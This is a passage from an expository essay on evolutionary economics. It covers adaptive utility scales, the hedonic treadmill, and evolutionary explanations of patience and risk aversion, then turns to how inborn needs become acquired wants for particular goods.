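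The utility of a reward is the share of thresholds that lie below it. As the number of thresholds grows, this share approaches the reward's percentile among all the rewards the person meets. Utility therefore rises most steeply where rewards are most common. A meal that ranks near the top for someone who usually eats badly may rank near the bottom for someone who usually eats well.

The thresholds have to move when circumstances change, and *Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022) describes a simple rule for moving them. Whenever a reward falls into a band, the thresholds on either side move one small step towards each other. Bands that receive many rewards shrink, while others widen. A single threshold moves up after a reward above it and down after a reward below it, so it settles near the median reward. Robson and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps,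 this rule brings any number of thresholds close to their best positions. If the aim is to limit how much is lost through mistakes as well as how many there are, more thresholds should sit among the rarer rewards, and a similar rule comes close to the best arrangement without quite reaching it.

A shift in a person's scale changes how different two rewards feel and how reliably the person can tell them apart. The person still ranks more above less, so an economist who uses only rankings, as Hicks did, would often see no change.

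### Rising pay and the treadmill

Thresholds that follow a person's income will lag behind it while it grows. With a single threshold, the effect takes only a line or two to derive. Suppose that utility is 1 for a reward above the threshold and 0 for one below, and let $q$ be the share of rewards below it. The threshold moves up a step with probability $1-q$ and down a step with probability $q$, so on average it climbs $1-2q$ steps in each period. If all rewards rise by a fraction $r$ of a step in each period, the threshold keeps pace only when $1-2q=r$. Average utility is then

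$$1-q=\frac{1+r}{2}.$$

Average utility is 0.6 when rewards rise by a fifth of a step each period, 0.5 when they stay level, and 0.4 when they fall at the same rate. A worker who judges a job by average utility will therefore prefer rising pay. In this simplified model, the level of pay makes no lasting difference to utility, which is hard to believe of anyone who has been poor.

Robson and Robalino connect this result with the fact that wages tend to rise the longer people stay with a firm. The usual explanation is that workers become more productive, or that the firm wants to keep workers it has trained. Robson and Robalino cite work by Robert Frank and Robert Hutchens on airline pilots, who often arrive with most of their training from the military, and on intercity bus drivers, who have little room to improve. Pay rises with length of service in both jobs, and Frank and Hutchens concluded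 that workers like their consumption to rise. This fits the model, though an employer might also defer some pay so that workers have more to lose if dismissed.

The *hedonic treadmill* is the tendency of satisfaction to drift back towards its old level after a gain. Robson and Robalino simulated it with nine thresholds. For the first 20,000 periods, all rewards between 0 and 1 were equally likely. High rewards then became much more common, raising the average reward from 0.5 to 0.83. With the old thresholds still in place, average utility jumped from 0.5 to about 0.87. The thresholds then moved up, and average utility returned to 0.5 even though the improvement in rewards was permanent. A reward of 0.6, which had exceeded most others before the change, now fell below the lowest threshold.

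The evidence from people is less clear. Robson and Robalino describe a study by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, who found that students in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and in Los Angeles were about equally satisfied with their lives, although the Michigan students expected Californians to be considerably happier. People getting used to sunshine could explain the similar satisfaction. But the study did not follow anyone who moved, so it is also possible that the weather may never have made much difference.

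The treadmill might also explain the *Easterlin paradox*, named after the economist Richard Easterlin. Richer people report more satisfaction than poorer people in the same country, and richer countries report more than poorer ones, but there is less evidence that satisfaction rises over time as a whole country grows richer. If people's scales follow the incomes around them, steady growth would keep satisfaction higher than stagnation would, but wouldn't make it rise. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers dispute the paradox and argue that growth does make people happier. The Happier Lives Institute's *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* (2022) supports Easterlin's view. Even if Easterlin is right about people's answers, they may be using the survey's scale differently as living standards rise, rather than feeling the same as before.

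### Juice and dopamine

Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, looked for utility in the brains of two monkeys. They first measured each monkey's utility for fruit juice from its choices between a safe amount and a gamble with two equally likely amounts. On one day, for example, a monkey was indifferent between 0.76 millilitres for certain and a gamble between 0.1 and 1.2, so the utility of 0.76 was halfway between the utilities of the other two amounts. The experimenters repeatedly split the range this way to draw a utility curve for each monkey. Both curves were S-shaped, steepest in the middle, and they predicted the monkeys' choices in 12 new gambles well.

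The experimenters then recorded 83 neurons that release *dopamine*, a chemical messenger involved in learning and motivation. These neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected. During the recordings, the monkeys made no choices. They saw a cue for one of three gambles, which paid 0.1 or 0.4, 0.5 or 0.8, and 0.9 or 1.2 millilitres of juice, and then received one of the two amounts. The larger amount was always 0.15 millilitres above the gamble's average, so it exceeded expectations by the same volume each time. But the neurons responded about twice as strongly in the middle gamble, where the utility curve was steepest. Their response followed *marginal utility*, the extra utility from a little more juice.

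The experimenters obtained the curve from choices alone and then found its slope in a different task. This gives some support to the idea that utility has a size as well as an order, and might be the kind of independent grounds Hicks allowed for.

The study gives weaker support to two further claims. The first, made by Robson and Robalino, is that this neural activity drives choice. The recordings can't establish that, because they were made while the monkeys had no choice. The later *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* proposes a mechanism by which animals come to choose the best rewards, with a dopamine signal of this kind as its key part. The second claim is that utility adapts. When Stauffer and colleagues measured utility over a smaller range, from 0 to 0.5 millilitres, they found only the lower part of the original curve. A fully adapted scale would have stretched to fit the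 new range, though the monkeys may have needed longer to adjust. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, cite an earlier monkey study by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz as evidence that the brain encodes relative rather than absolute preferences.

Robson and Robalino report that dopamine's exact role is still in dispute, with some researchers linking it to learning and others to wanting, and that pleasure seems to depend more on the brain's opioid receptors than on dopamine. If wanting and enjoying rely on partly separate systems, a person could want something strongly and then not enjoy it much.

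### Appetite in a time of plenty

An inherited taste reflects the conditions in which it spread, and it can become harmful when those conditions change. Biologists call this *mismatch*. Suppose overeating adds 10 to fitness if a famine follows and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. If famine follows one year in five, overeating adds an average of $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2$. If it follows one year in a thousand, overeating subtracts an average of almost 1. A large appetite that spread when famines were frequent will do harm when they are rare, and it will take many generations to change.

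Samuelson and Swinkels explain why selection could have given people an appetite that stays strong even when they know food is plentiful. For most of human history, a long run of good years was poor evidence that the next year would be good too, and nobody lived long enough to learn how often famines came. People who ate less because food seemed plentiful would sometimes have starved, so those whose appetite didn't depend on that impression did better. The same appetite is a disadvantage for people who live near a supermarket and are right to think that food is plentiful.

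Samuelson and Swinkels use a similar argument to explain temptation. Hunters can judge fairly well whether a particular hunt is dangerous, but not whether it is safe to leave food uneaten. Suppose that eating a steak adds 3 units of utility, and that leaving one uneaten in plain sight subtracts 3. At the table the difference is 6, so only a very strong reason will stop someone from eating. For someone deciding whether to hunt, the difference is only 3, because if he stays at home there is no uneaten steak to bother him. A moderate danger is then enough to keep him at home. He therefore weighs danger sensibly and rarely wastes food. The same design makes cashews hard to resist on the coffee table and easy to leave in the pantry. A diner may order the steak and still wish she had never entered the restaurant. On this view the inner conflict is useful in itself and would exist without any mismatch,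 though abundant food makes people feel it much more often.

People also create mismatches by pursuing what they want. In *Evolving Preferences*, Pirinsky (2026) assumes that the reward from a thing reflects both its usefulness and its scarcity, and argues that societies make the most rewarding things less scarce by seeking them out. For example, people loved sugar when it was rare, planted cane and beet until it was cheap, and still love it now.

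Such tastes suit economic models well. Rayo and Robson hope that biology will supply a utility function that is "exogenous and invariant", and Robson and Robalino call evolution the obvious candidate for justifying the usual assumption that preferences are fixed, at least in the short run. A tax on soft drinks may change how much sugar people buy, but it won't change their inborn liking for sweetness, so a forecaster can safely treat that liking as fixed. But the liking also stays the same when sugar becomes abundant, which is why it can become harmful.

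Mismatch is only one reason to doubt that satisfying evolved tastes makes people better off. Even where conditions haven't changed, a taste spreads because its carriers leave more descendants, whether or not they enjoy their lives. Jealousy and restless ambition may have spread this way. Satisfying an evolved taste can still make people better off, as eating usually does for a hungry person. But the fact that a want is natural isn't enough to show that people are better off when they satisfy it.

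### What people choose and what they feel

Schkade and Kahneman thought their Michigan students were making a mistake. They distinguished *decision utility*, which guides a choice, from *experienced utility*, which is how satisfying the result turns out to be. If someone moves to California because she expects to be much happier there, and she isn't, her decision utility was too high. Robson and Samuelson accept the distinction but argue that natural selection could have produced the gap between the two utilities because the gap leads to better choices.

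Their model has two periods. A person might choose where to live in the first and how to live there in the second. Utility has an upper and a lower limit, and people can't reliably detect small differences in it. As in the threshold model, utility therefore works best if it changes most steeply around the results a person is likely to get. In the simplest case there is a single bar, and utility is 1 if total fitness is above it and 0 if below. The bar works best at the total that good choices would produce on average. After the first period that average has changed, so the bar moves.

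Suppose that good choices add 10 to fitness in each period on average. Before the first choice, the bar is at 20. If the first period brings 14, the bar rises to 24. If the second period then brings 8, the total is 22, which would have looked like a success at the start but now feels like a failure. If the first period instead brings only 6, the bar falls to 16. A second period of 12 then makes a total of 18, which would have looked like a failure at the start but now feels like a success.

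It matters in the model that people don't foresee this. However the first period turns out, the bar moves so that someone who then chooses well has an even chance of clearing it. A person who knew that would see no reason to choose a good place to live over a bad one. Robson and Samuelson conclude that people who ignore the coming adjustment make choices that are better for their fitness than people who anticipate it do.

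They also show how foresight could make people too willing to invest. Suppose that effort $x$, from 0 to 1, lowers fitness by $x^2$ in each of two periods and raises it by $2x$ in the second. The best effort is $\tfrac12$, for a net gain of $\tfrac12$. Someone who knows that the bar will move to allow for the loss counts only the benefit, so she puts in the full effort of 1 and her net gain is zero.

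This is hard to reconcile with the explanation of rising pay, in which Robson and Robalino assume that workers correctly foresee how their utility will adapt to each path of income. Each assumption might hold for different choices, since people may have more experience of getting used to a pay rise than of moving to another state. But economists who rely on both need a way to predict when people will foresee their own adaptation.

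People systematically mispredict their experienced utility, so Kahneman and Sugden (2005) explored basing economic appraisal on experienced utility itself. One way to measure it is to ask people how they felt during each episode of the previous day. Robson and Samuelson reply that choices based on experienced utility could only lower fitness. They add that people have no moral duty to maximise fitness, and that without fitness as a guide there is little reason to treat either kind of utility as the right welfare standard.

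The reply shows that a gap between expectation and experience need not be a defect in the design, but the person who moved to California may still have cause for regret. If she moved to feel happier, the evidence about Californians gives her a reason to reconsider by her own standard, even though the illusion served her ancestors. If she moved to be near her daughter, a satisfaction score that returns to its old level doesn't show that she was wrong to move. Experienced utility has another weakness as a standard, because people may also get used to bad conditions. Someone who has lived with pain for years may report an ordinary level of satisfaction and still give a great deal to be rid of the pain.

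Consumer surplus depends on decision utility, since it starts from what buyers would pay before they know how a purchase will turn out. Marshall's assumption that satisfaction roughly matches expectation is probably safe for tea, which most buyers have drunk many times. It may be badly wrong for a house in California, and the surplus could then be large even if the buyer ends up no happier.

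## How selection could shape patience and attitudes to risk

Saving, buying insurance and moving to California all depend on how people weigh later benefits against earlier ones, and safe options against risky ones. *Time preference* is the extent to which a person values a benefit less because it comes later. Economists usually express it as a discount rate. Someone with a discount rate of 2 per cent a year values a benefit a year away about 2 per cent less than the same benefit today. A *risk-averse* person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. Most models take both attitudes as given, but some economists and anthropologists have tried to derive them by using birth and death rates to work out which attitudes would make the people who have them multiply fastest.

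### Why a later birth counts for less

Suppose a population grows by 0.5 per cent a year, and each adult has a 1.5 per cent chance of dying in any year. A woman can have a child now or in ten years. If she waits, she has a 14 per cent chance of dying first. If she survives, her child will make up a smaller share of the population, which will have grown by 5 per cent. Together these effects make the later birth worth about 0.82 times as much as the earlier one, which is the same as discounting it at 2 per cent a year.

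The general rule comes from the *Euler–Lotka equation*. Let $l_a$ be the chance that a newborn survives to age $a$, and $m_a$ the average number of offspring that a survivor has at that age. To keep things simple, count only mothers and daughters. The births in year $t$ are then

$$B(t)=\sum_a l_a m_a B(t-a).$$

If births grow by a constant factor $\lambda$ each year, then $B(t-a)=B(t)/\lambda^a$. Dividing both sides by $B(t)$ gives

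$$1=\sum_a \frac{l_a m_a}{\lambda^a}.$$

Selection favours the type with the largest $\lambda$. Each birth at age $a$ has weight $l_a/\lambda^a$, so it counts for less if the mother may die before that age or if the population is growing.

Two examples separate these effects. Suppose people reproduce only at ages 1 and 2, and half of them die at each step. A type with one birth at age 1 and two at age 2 just replaces itself, since $\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac14\times2=1$. A type that skips the early birth needs four births at age 2 to do the same, so two extra later births replace one early one. Now suppose instead that nobody dies young but the population doubles at each step. The two types again grow equally fast, since $\tfrac12+\tfrac24=1$ and $\tfrac44=1$.

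One birth now is worth $\lambda/S$ births a year later, where $\lambda$ is the factor by which the population grows each year and $S$ is the chance of surviving the year. The discount rate is the logarithm of this ratio, $\ln\lambda-\ln S$, which equals the population growth rate plus the mortality rate.

In *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, Robson and Samuelson (2008) assume that a person's food, shelter and status at each age affect how many children they have at that age. Selection then favours people whose preference for having these things earlier matches the value of earlier births. They behave as economists normally assume, discounting each year's utility at a constant rate and adding up the results.

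It is less obvious how such a taste could have mattered to hunter-gatherers, who had to eat most of their food right away and so could hardly save. Robson and Robalino point out that hunter-gatherer children eat far more than they produce, while adults produce far more than they eat. In effect, children borrow from adults and repay the loan by feeding the next generation. A group that shares food in the way that makes it grow fastest behaves as if each member could borrow and save over a lifetime. Robson and Robalino admit that it isn't clear how selfish people could keep up such wide sharing, but anthropologists have observed it.

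The predicted discount rate also looks too low. A population that grew by 0.5 per cent a year for 10,000 years would multiply by about $5\times10^{21}$, so average growth over human evolution must have been close to zero. Mortality is then the only remaining source of discounting, and Robson and Samuelson cite estimates of mortality among present-day hunter-gatherers of 1 per cent a year for ten-year-olds and 4 per cent for sixty-year-olds. Some studies have found discount rates as high as 12 to 20 per cent in modern people.

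### A mother's gift to her daughter

The anthropologist Alan Rogers had already proposed another source of impatience: a child carries only half of each parent's genes. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, considered a mother who gives something up now so that her daughter will have more when she reaches her mother's present age. At the same age, the two have the same number of expected births ahead of them. But the daughter has only an even chance of carrying a rare gene that led her mother to make the gift. The gene spreads only if the daughter gains more than twice what the mother gives up. If a generation lasts $T$ years and the population is not growing, the discount rate $i$ satisfies

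$$e^{iT}=2,\qquad i=\frac{\ln 2}{T}.$$

For a generation of 28.9 years, as in Taiwan in 1906, this gives a rate of 2.4 per cent a year. Rogers argued that long-term interest rates, after inflation, should settle at about 2 per cent, and thought this fitted the facts reasonably well.

Rogers also calculated how discounting should change with age. A 20-year-old woman should discount a benefit five years away at 5.9 per cent a year, and one twenty years away at an average of 3.2 per cent, which makes the later benefit worth about 53 per cent of its face value to her. Young adults should be especially impatient because most of their childbearing is ahead of them, so surviving now protects more future births than surviving at 40. Rogers noted that studies of students tend to find rapid discounting, while studies of people near retirement do not. The finding that younger smokers are more myopic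 also fits this prediction, although younger and older people differ in many ways besides remaining fertility.

In this model the discount rate for a given year depends mainly on how old the person will be then. A woman who decides at 20 how she will live at 40 therefore has no reason to change her mind at 40. So the model can't explain why people would pay to limit their own phone use. Collins, Baer and Weber (2016), in *Evolutionary Biology in Economics*, describe a model by Peter Sozou that might explain this. It assumes that people don't know how likely they are to lose a promised reward. Suppose the chance of losing it is either 10 per cent a year or zero, and both are equally likely. The risk in the first year is then 5 per cent. A reward that has lasted ten years is probably safe, so the risk in the eleventh year is only 2.6 per cent. Someone who discounts this way is most impatient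 about the near future, which can lead them to abandon earlier plans.

In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, a comment that shares the title of Rogers's article, Robson and Szentes (2008) accepted that the half share of genes matters but denied that it leads to a particular interest rate. Suppose one mother has a daughter at 20 and another at 30. The first is just willing to save for her daughter's twentieth birthday if her savings will double in 20 years, which takes an interest rate of 3.5 per cent. The second needs her savings to double in 30 years, which takes 2.3 per cent. A single market rate can't satisfy both conditions, so most gifts of this kind will be either zero or as large as possible. In their own example, mothers save only for daughters who will be younger than they are now, and the interest rate at which they do so depends on how much extra food improves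 survival at each age.

Rogers also valued all daughters equally, although a daughter whose mother has saved for her is more likely to survive than one who receives nothing. In Robson and Szentes's example, mothers who followed Rogers's rule would save too little. Rogers left out the chance that a daughter might die before she received the gift, too. These objections seem to refute the 2 per cent figure, and its rough agreement with actual interest rates may well be a coincidence.

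Later models differ on how patience should change with age. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, conclude that younger people may well be "too impatient" and older people "too patient". According to *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, discount rates are likely to be U-shaped, which would make people most patient in the middle of life.

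### Luck that everyone shares

Suppose people of one type take a gamble that gives each 1 or 3 offspring with equal odds, and each generation dies before the next one reproduces. If each person's outcome is independent of the others', about half of a large population will have 1 and half will have 3. The average is 2, so the type doubles each generation. After ten generations there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ people for every one at the start.

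If everyone shares the same luck, every member of the type has 1 offspring in a bad generation and 3 in a good one. Ten generations typically include five of each, so the type multiplies by only $1^5\times3^5=243$. The average over all possible histories is still 1,024, but rare runs of good generations raise it. Ten good generations in a row, which have a chance of 1 in 1,024, would multiply the type by 59,049.

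People who take a safe option of 1.9 offspring multiply by $1.9^{10}\approx613$. They fall behind those who gamble with separate luck but usually overtake those who gamble with shared luck. The shared gamble still beats the safe option 38 per cent of the time after ten generations, but only about 4 per cent of the time after a hundred. In the long run, what matters is the average of the logarithm:

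$$\underbrace{\ln\frac{1+3}{2}=0.69}_{\text{separate luck}}\;>\;\underbrace{\ln1.9=0.64}_{\text{safe}}\;>\;\underbrace{\frac{\ln1+\ln3}{2}=0.55}_{\text{shared luck}}.$$

Selection should therefore make people more averse to a risk they share with everyone than to a private risk with the same odds, a result Robson derived in 1996. In the standard theory of choice under risk, people care only about the odds of their own outcomes, so whether their neighbours win or lose at the same time should make no difference to them.

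For private risks, selection favours whatever gives the most offspring on average, but this can still make people cautious with food. If the number of offspring is the square root of the amount of food, 4 units for certain give 2 offspring, while an even gamble between 0 and 8 units gives an average of 1.41. Selection can also favour gambling when reproduction depends on reaching a threshold. Collins and colleagues describe a model by Rubin and Paul in which a man needs a certain income to attract a mate. A man just below that income has little to lose from a gamble, unlike a man just above it.

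Shared risk may also help explain why people differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose one person in five takes the shared gamble and the others take the safe 1.9. The average is 2.12 in a good generation and 1.72 in a bad one, so over ten generations the group typically multiplies by $(2.12\times1.72)^5\approx645$, compared with 613 if everyone played safe. Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, show that a population grows fastest when people differ in how much they dislike risk. Growth is nearly as high as possible when a standard measure of risk aversion is spread evenly between 0 (indifference to risk) and 2. This result counts against Stigler and Becker's claim that everyone has the same tastes, but not against their claim that tastes are stable.

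### Disasters as a reason for impatience

Robson and Samuelson used shared risk to explain why people discount faster than growth and mortality seem to imply. A disaster that is equally deadly at every age shrinks the population without changing the balance between young and old. In that case, a woman who delays a birth falls behind at the rate the population would grow if nobody died. Robson and Robalino put this rate at 5.5 per cent a year, assuming women have an average of 0.15 daughters a year between the ages of 15 and 45.

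For long-run growth to be zero, deaths must have cancelled that 5.5 per cent. Accidents and disease might account for about 2 points. The rest could come from a disaster that strikes in one year out of a hundred and leaves only 3 per cent of people alive. Such a disaster would add only about 1 point to a person's average yearly risk of dying, but it would lower long-run growth by about 3.5 points, because $0.01\times\ln0.03\approx-0.035$. Milder disasters that killed half the population about once every twenty years would have about the same effect on growth.

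Robson and Robalino cite DNA evidence that the population of human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. But one such loss in a million years would lower average growth by less than 0.001 per cent a year. For the explanation to work, disasters would have to happen thousands of times more often. Robson and Robalino reply that such events could have left no trace in the geological record, which is possible but isn't evidence that they happened. They also doubt that the higher rates from experiments are realistic, and say that a rate of about 5 per cent, which is still well short of 12 per cent, covers most estimates from outside the laboratory.

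Even a correct explanation of impatience would not show how much weight a government should give to the future. Robson and Robalino acknowledge that Nicholas Stern, in his review of climate change, defended a rate of time preference close to zero on ethical grounds, without claiming that people are that patient in their own lives.

### Testing the aversion to shared risk

Whether shared risk is a disadvantage depends partly on how soon children can have children of their own. Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes modelled a population in continuous time, in which people of every age, including newborns, are equally likely to give birth at any moment. Suppose this population grows at 4 per cent a year in good times and not at all in bad times, and the two are equally common. Over a century it typically multiplies by $e^{0.04\times50}=7.4$, the same as at a steady 2 per cent. Sharing the risk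 makes no difference here because children born early in a good spell can have children of their own before it ends.

Robson and Samuelson replied in 2019 that the difference generally returns once fertility or mortality depends on age. This seems the more realistic case, since people can't have children until their teens. Selection then usually favors private risk over shared risk, though not always. Because the theory allows exceptions, Ryan Oprea and Robalino ran an experiment in 2024, which Robson and Robalino describe.

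Each participant chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50. A laser then fired at a random height. The participant earned a fixed amount for each box if the laser passed above the stack, and nothing if it hit the stack. Someone who cared only about average earnings would stack 25 boxes. Participants who played alone stacked 19.5 on average, a normal amount of caution for such experiments.

Each participant also played one of three versions with 30 other people. In the first, the participant chose the height of everyone's stack, and all 31 faced the same laser. Participants took less risk than they did alone, perhaps because they disliked gambling with other people's money. In the second, everyone still faced the same laser, but participants saw the others' stacks and chose only their own. They were again more cautious than when alone. In the third, the participant's own stack hung from the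 ceiling, so a shot that missed it was more likely to hit the others. Participants took slightly more risk than when alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. If participants had been cautious merely because they could see other people's stacks, they should have been cautious here too.

The results fit Robson's prediction, but the effect was small. When participants chose for everyone, a measure of their willingness to take risks fell by 0.0118 from 0.738, or about a fifth of a box in the experimenters' formula. Robson and Robalino say the effect is similar in size to the difference between men and women. The theory concerns risks shared by a large population, so applying it to 31 people requires assuming that people follow a rule of thumb even in small groups.

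A desire to do better than others could produce the same behaviour, since someone with that desire values winning more when others lose. Selection might have produced this desire too. Robson and Robalino cite a model by Curry in which the most successful type cares about having more offspring than other people. But people could also learn to be competitive at school or at work, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

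### Genes, culture or present conditions

Twin studies estimate *heritability*, the share of the variation between people that genes account for. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary. If attitudes to risk correlate at 0.3 between identical twins and 0.2 between fraternal twins, doubling the gap gives a heritability of 20 per cent. *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking* (Cesarini and colleagues, 2009) found a heritability of about 20 per cent in Swedish twins. The remaining 80 per cent includes upbringing, experience and measurement error. Such estimates assume that identical twins don't have more similar upbringings than fraternal twins.

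Karlsson Linnér and colleagues (2019), in *Genome-wide association analyses of risk tolerance and risky behaviors*, used genetic data on more than a million people and found 99 regions of DNA associated with willingness to take risks. A score that combined the effects of many variants predicted less than 2 per cent of the differences between people in this willingness. Genes seem to influence attitudes to risk through many very small effects.

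Twin and genome studies can help separate genes from other causes of differences between people, but they can't show whether selection produced the average level of patience or caution. Almost everyone inherits two eyes, so genes explain very little of the variation in how many eyes people have. A taste that selection had made universal would likewise have a heritability close to zero.

The Global Preference Survey, which Falk and colleagues reported in 2018, measured time preference, risk preference and several social attitudes among 80,000 people in 76 countries. Average preferences differ substantially between countries, but people within the same country differ even more. On average, Swedes are among the most patient people surveyed, and Egyptians are among the less patient. The survey alone can't show why, since the two populations also differ in ancestry, schooling, income and access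 to credit. In later work, Anke Becker, Benjamin Enke and Falk found larger differences in preferences between populations whose ancestors separated longer ago. This suggests that history matters, but the differences could come from customs, genes or both, since each has had more time to diverge.

Galor and Özak (2016), in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference*, trace some of the variation in patience to farming. Where crops gave a high return, people had more to gain by planting and waiting for the harvest. Galor and Özak measured the yields that climate and soil made possible before industrialisation rather than actual yields, which patient farmers might have raised. People whose ancestors came from high-yield regions tend to be more oriented towards the long term today. The same pattern appears among immigrants' children who grew up in the same country, so present conditions are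 unlikely to be the whole explanation. But parents pass on both genes and habits, and Galor and Özak allow for learning as well as selection.

Present conditions can also affect people's patience if people inherit a tendency to adjust it to their surroundings. Robson and Robalino argue that selection favours this tendency if people can tell when conditions change. They give the example of North American red squirrels, which began to breed 18 days earlier when spruce cones became more abundant. If people adjust in a similar way, two people with the same genes could differ in patience because one grew up in a more dangerous place.

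The evidence for such effects in people is weak. An influential 2011 study linked childhood poverty to riskier and more impulsive choices under threat. Dolan (2025), in *New psychology research challenges influential theory linking childhood poverty to risk-taking*, reports on an attempt to repeat the study. The results suggest that the link may be much weaker than psychologists had thought.

### A story fitted to a known result?

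There is so little direct evidence about the past that readers may suspect evolutionary economists of inventing a history that leads to the behaviour they already observe. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen makes a similar charge against Robson's work on why people have utility functions, complaining that Robson chose problems that suit mathematical analysis and did not try to show that human ancestors faced them. One of these problems was a repeated choice between gambles, with a new and better gamble occasionally appearing.

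Vromen does not think it is circular to use economic theory to study how economic behaviour evolved, because such a study could find that people who made decisions in some other way would have left more descendants. Vromen accepts that Robson's conclusions may all be right but doubts the arguments for them.

The charge seems fair for much of the work on patience. Economists had measured discount rates before they built these models. When growth and mortality could not account for the measured rates, Robson and Samuelson added shared disasters. Robson and Robalino then chose how often disasters strike so that long-run growth would be zero. Collins and colleagues conclude that evolutionary theory has provided "little guidance" on what rate of time preference or level of risk aversion economists should use.

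Robson and Robalino reply that their prediction about shared risk "came from left field". Robson published the theory in 1996, long before the box experiment, and standard theory gave economists no reason to expect the result. This is a good answer for that prediction. But before the experiment, Oprea and Robalino had worked out that people should dislike shared risk if it slows growth, as in Robson's model, be indifferent to it if it doesn't affect growth, as in Robatto and Szentes's, and like it if it speeds growth. So whatever the participants did, some evolutionary model would have fitted. The experiment therefore supports Robson's model over Robatto and Szentes's more strongly than it supports selection over upbringing.

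Sadowski and Sarver (2026), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences*, use a model that generalises Robson's. They conclude that selection favours people who keep to consistent plans as they learn more, but whose choices still depend in systematic ways on outcomes that can no longer happen. Experimenters could test for this pattern without knowing anything about life in the distant past.

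Robson and Robalino also propose a test for patience. Since long-run population growth must have been close to zero everywhere, places with high death rates must also have had high birth rates, and selection should have made people there less patient. They ask whether Swedes had lower mortality and fertility than Egyptians over the last few thousand years. Estimates of those rates could prove the prediction wrong. Even if they supported it, culture could still be the explanation, because parents who had seen many people die young might have taught their children not to wait.

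## How general needs become wants for particular goods

Cola went on sale in the 1880s, far too recently for natural selection to have given anyone a taste for it. Yet many people now want cola, often a particular brand. People might inherit patience or caution, but they can't inherit wants for particular goods, because goods change much faster than genes. The economist Friedrich Hayek suspected that inborn wants may be as few as food, shelter and sex. The German economist Ulrich Witt has tried to explain how a few inherited needs can lead to an open-ended list of wants.

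### Learning to want a soft drink

In *Learning to consume*, Witt (2001) starts from needs that nearly everyone has for genetic reasons. Some are physical, such as the needs for food, water, sleep and warmth. Others are for affection, other people's respect, and what Witt calls arousal, meaning something to occupy the senses and the mind. An unmet need moves people to act, and the motive fades as they satisfy it.

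New wants grow out of these needs by association. When something a person is indifferent to repeatedly appears with something that meets a need, the person eventually finds the first thing rewarding in itself. Psychologists call this *conditioning*, and Witt calls the result an acquired want. For example, someone who often eats well with friends at a beautifully laid table may come to enjoy fine tableware even without food or company.

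Suppose a thirsty child drinks a cola and gets water and sugar. The colour of the can and the name on it mean nothing to the child at first, but they come with the sweetness every time, and often with cake and friends. Before long the child wants that cola and will complain about a different sweet drink. The child's inborn liking for sugar made it likely that they would come to want some sweet drink, but which one depended on their own history, and in another town it might have been ginger beer.

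A simple version of a rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 shows how quickly this could happen. Let $R$ be the size of the reward and $V_n$ the strength of the association after $n$ pairings. Each pairing closes a fraction $a$ of the remaining gap:

$$V_{n+1}=V_n+a(R-V_n).$$

If $a$ is 0.2, the association reaches 67 per cent of its full strength after five pairings and 89 per cent after ten. If the can then appears five times without the reward, the association falls to 29 per cent. Witt also held that an acquired want fades unless something occasionally confirms the association behind it.

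People also learn about goods deliberately, for example by finding out which shop is cheapest or which drink goes with pizza. This knowledge resembles Stigler and Becker's consumption capital. But Witt treats the acquired want as new, while Stigler and Becker would look for a fixed taste to explain it.

The two kinds of learning strengthen each other. Nobody can take in information about everything on sale, so people mostly notice information about things they already enjoy, and then do more of those things. An opera lover and a techno fan may start out with much the same needs, but each may end up unable to hear what the other hears in their favorite music. People who talk to each other a lot also tend to notice the same things, which helps explain why friends often share tastes.

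### Needs that fill up at different speeds

If cola only quenched thirst, most people would stop after a glass or two. Witt argues that people often keep consuming a good because it serves several needs, some harder to satisfy than others.

Suppose that a person's ideal number of glasses a day would be 2 for thirst, 1 for calories and 6 for stimulation and company, and that her dissatisfaction with each need grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. If the drinks are free, she chooses the number $x$ that maximises

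$$U(x)=-(x-2)^2-(x-1)^2-(x-6)^2.$$

The best choice is 3, the average of the three ideals, so she drinks one more glass than she would for thirst alone. If a manufacturer replaces the sugar with a calorie-free sweetener, the middle term disappears and the best choice rises to 4. Witt gives artificial sweeteners as an example of how producers get around people's limits.

Running shoes are different because satisfying a need with them doesn't use them up, at least not quickly. Witt calls such goods tools. A runner's body limits how far she can run in a day, but not how many pairs of shoes she can own. She may have one pair for mud, another for races and a third because she likes how it looks.

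In *The evolution of consumption and its welfare effects*, Witt (2016) uses American household budgets to illustrate how needs differ. Income per person rose about sixfold between 1901 and 2002, after inflation. Food's share of spending fell from 42.5 to 13.1 per cent, although the amount spent on food still rose by 46 per cent. Spending on entertainment rose fifteenfold, from $54 to $828 a year in 2002 prices. Witt argues that this is because people can eat only so much, but they get used to any level of stimulation and then need something stronger.

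The fall in food's share of spending is good evidence that hunger is easier to satisfy than most needs. The growth in entertainment spending is weaker evidence that the need for entertainment keeps renewing itself. Nobody could buy a television in 1901, so people then may have wanted as much entertainment as their great-grandchildren but had fewer ways to get it.

### Wanting things for use and for rank

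Runners may want a pair of shoes for use or for rank, and many want them for both. A runner who wants the shoes for their grip will value them just as much if everyone else buys a pair, but one who wants them because they are the most expensive shoes in the club will value them less.

In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes similarly distinguished *absolute needs*, which people feel whatever others have, from *relative needs*, which they feel only because meeting them brings a sense of superiority. He expected that within a hundred years people would satisfy their absolute needs well enough to turn most of their energy to other things, and imagined a 15-hour working week. He accepted that relative needs might be insatiable. People in rich countries are now several times richer than in 1930, as he predicted, but most full-time employees still work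 more than 30 hours a week. Relative needs may be part of the reason. Another reason is that many new goods, such as antibiotics, are useful regardless of what other people have.

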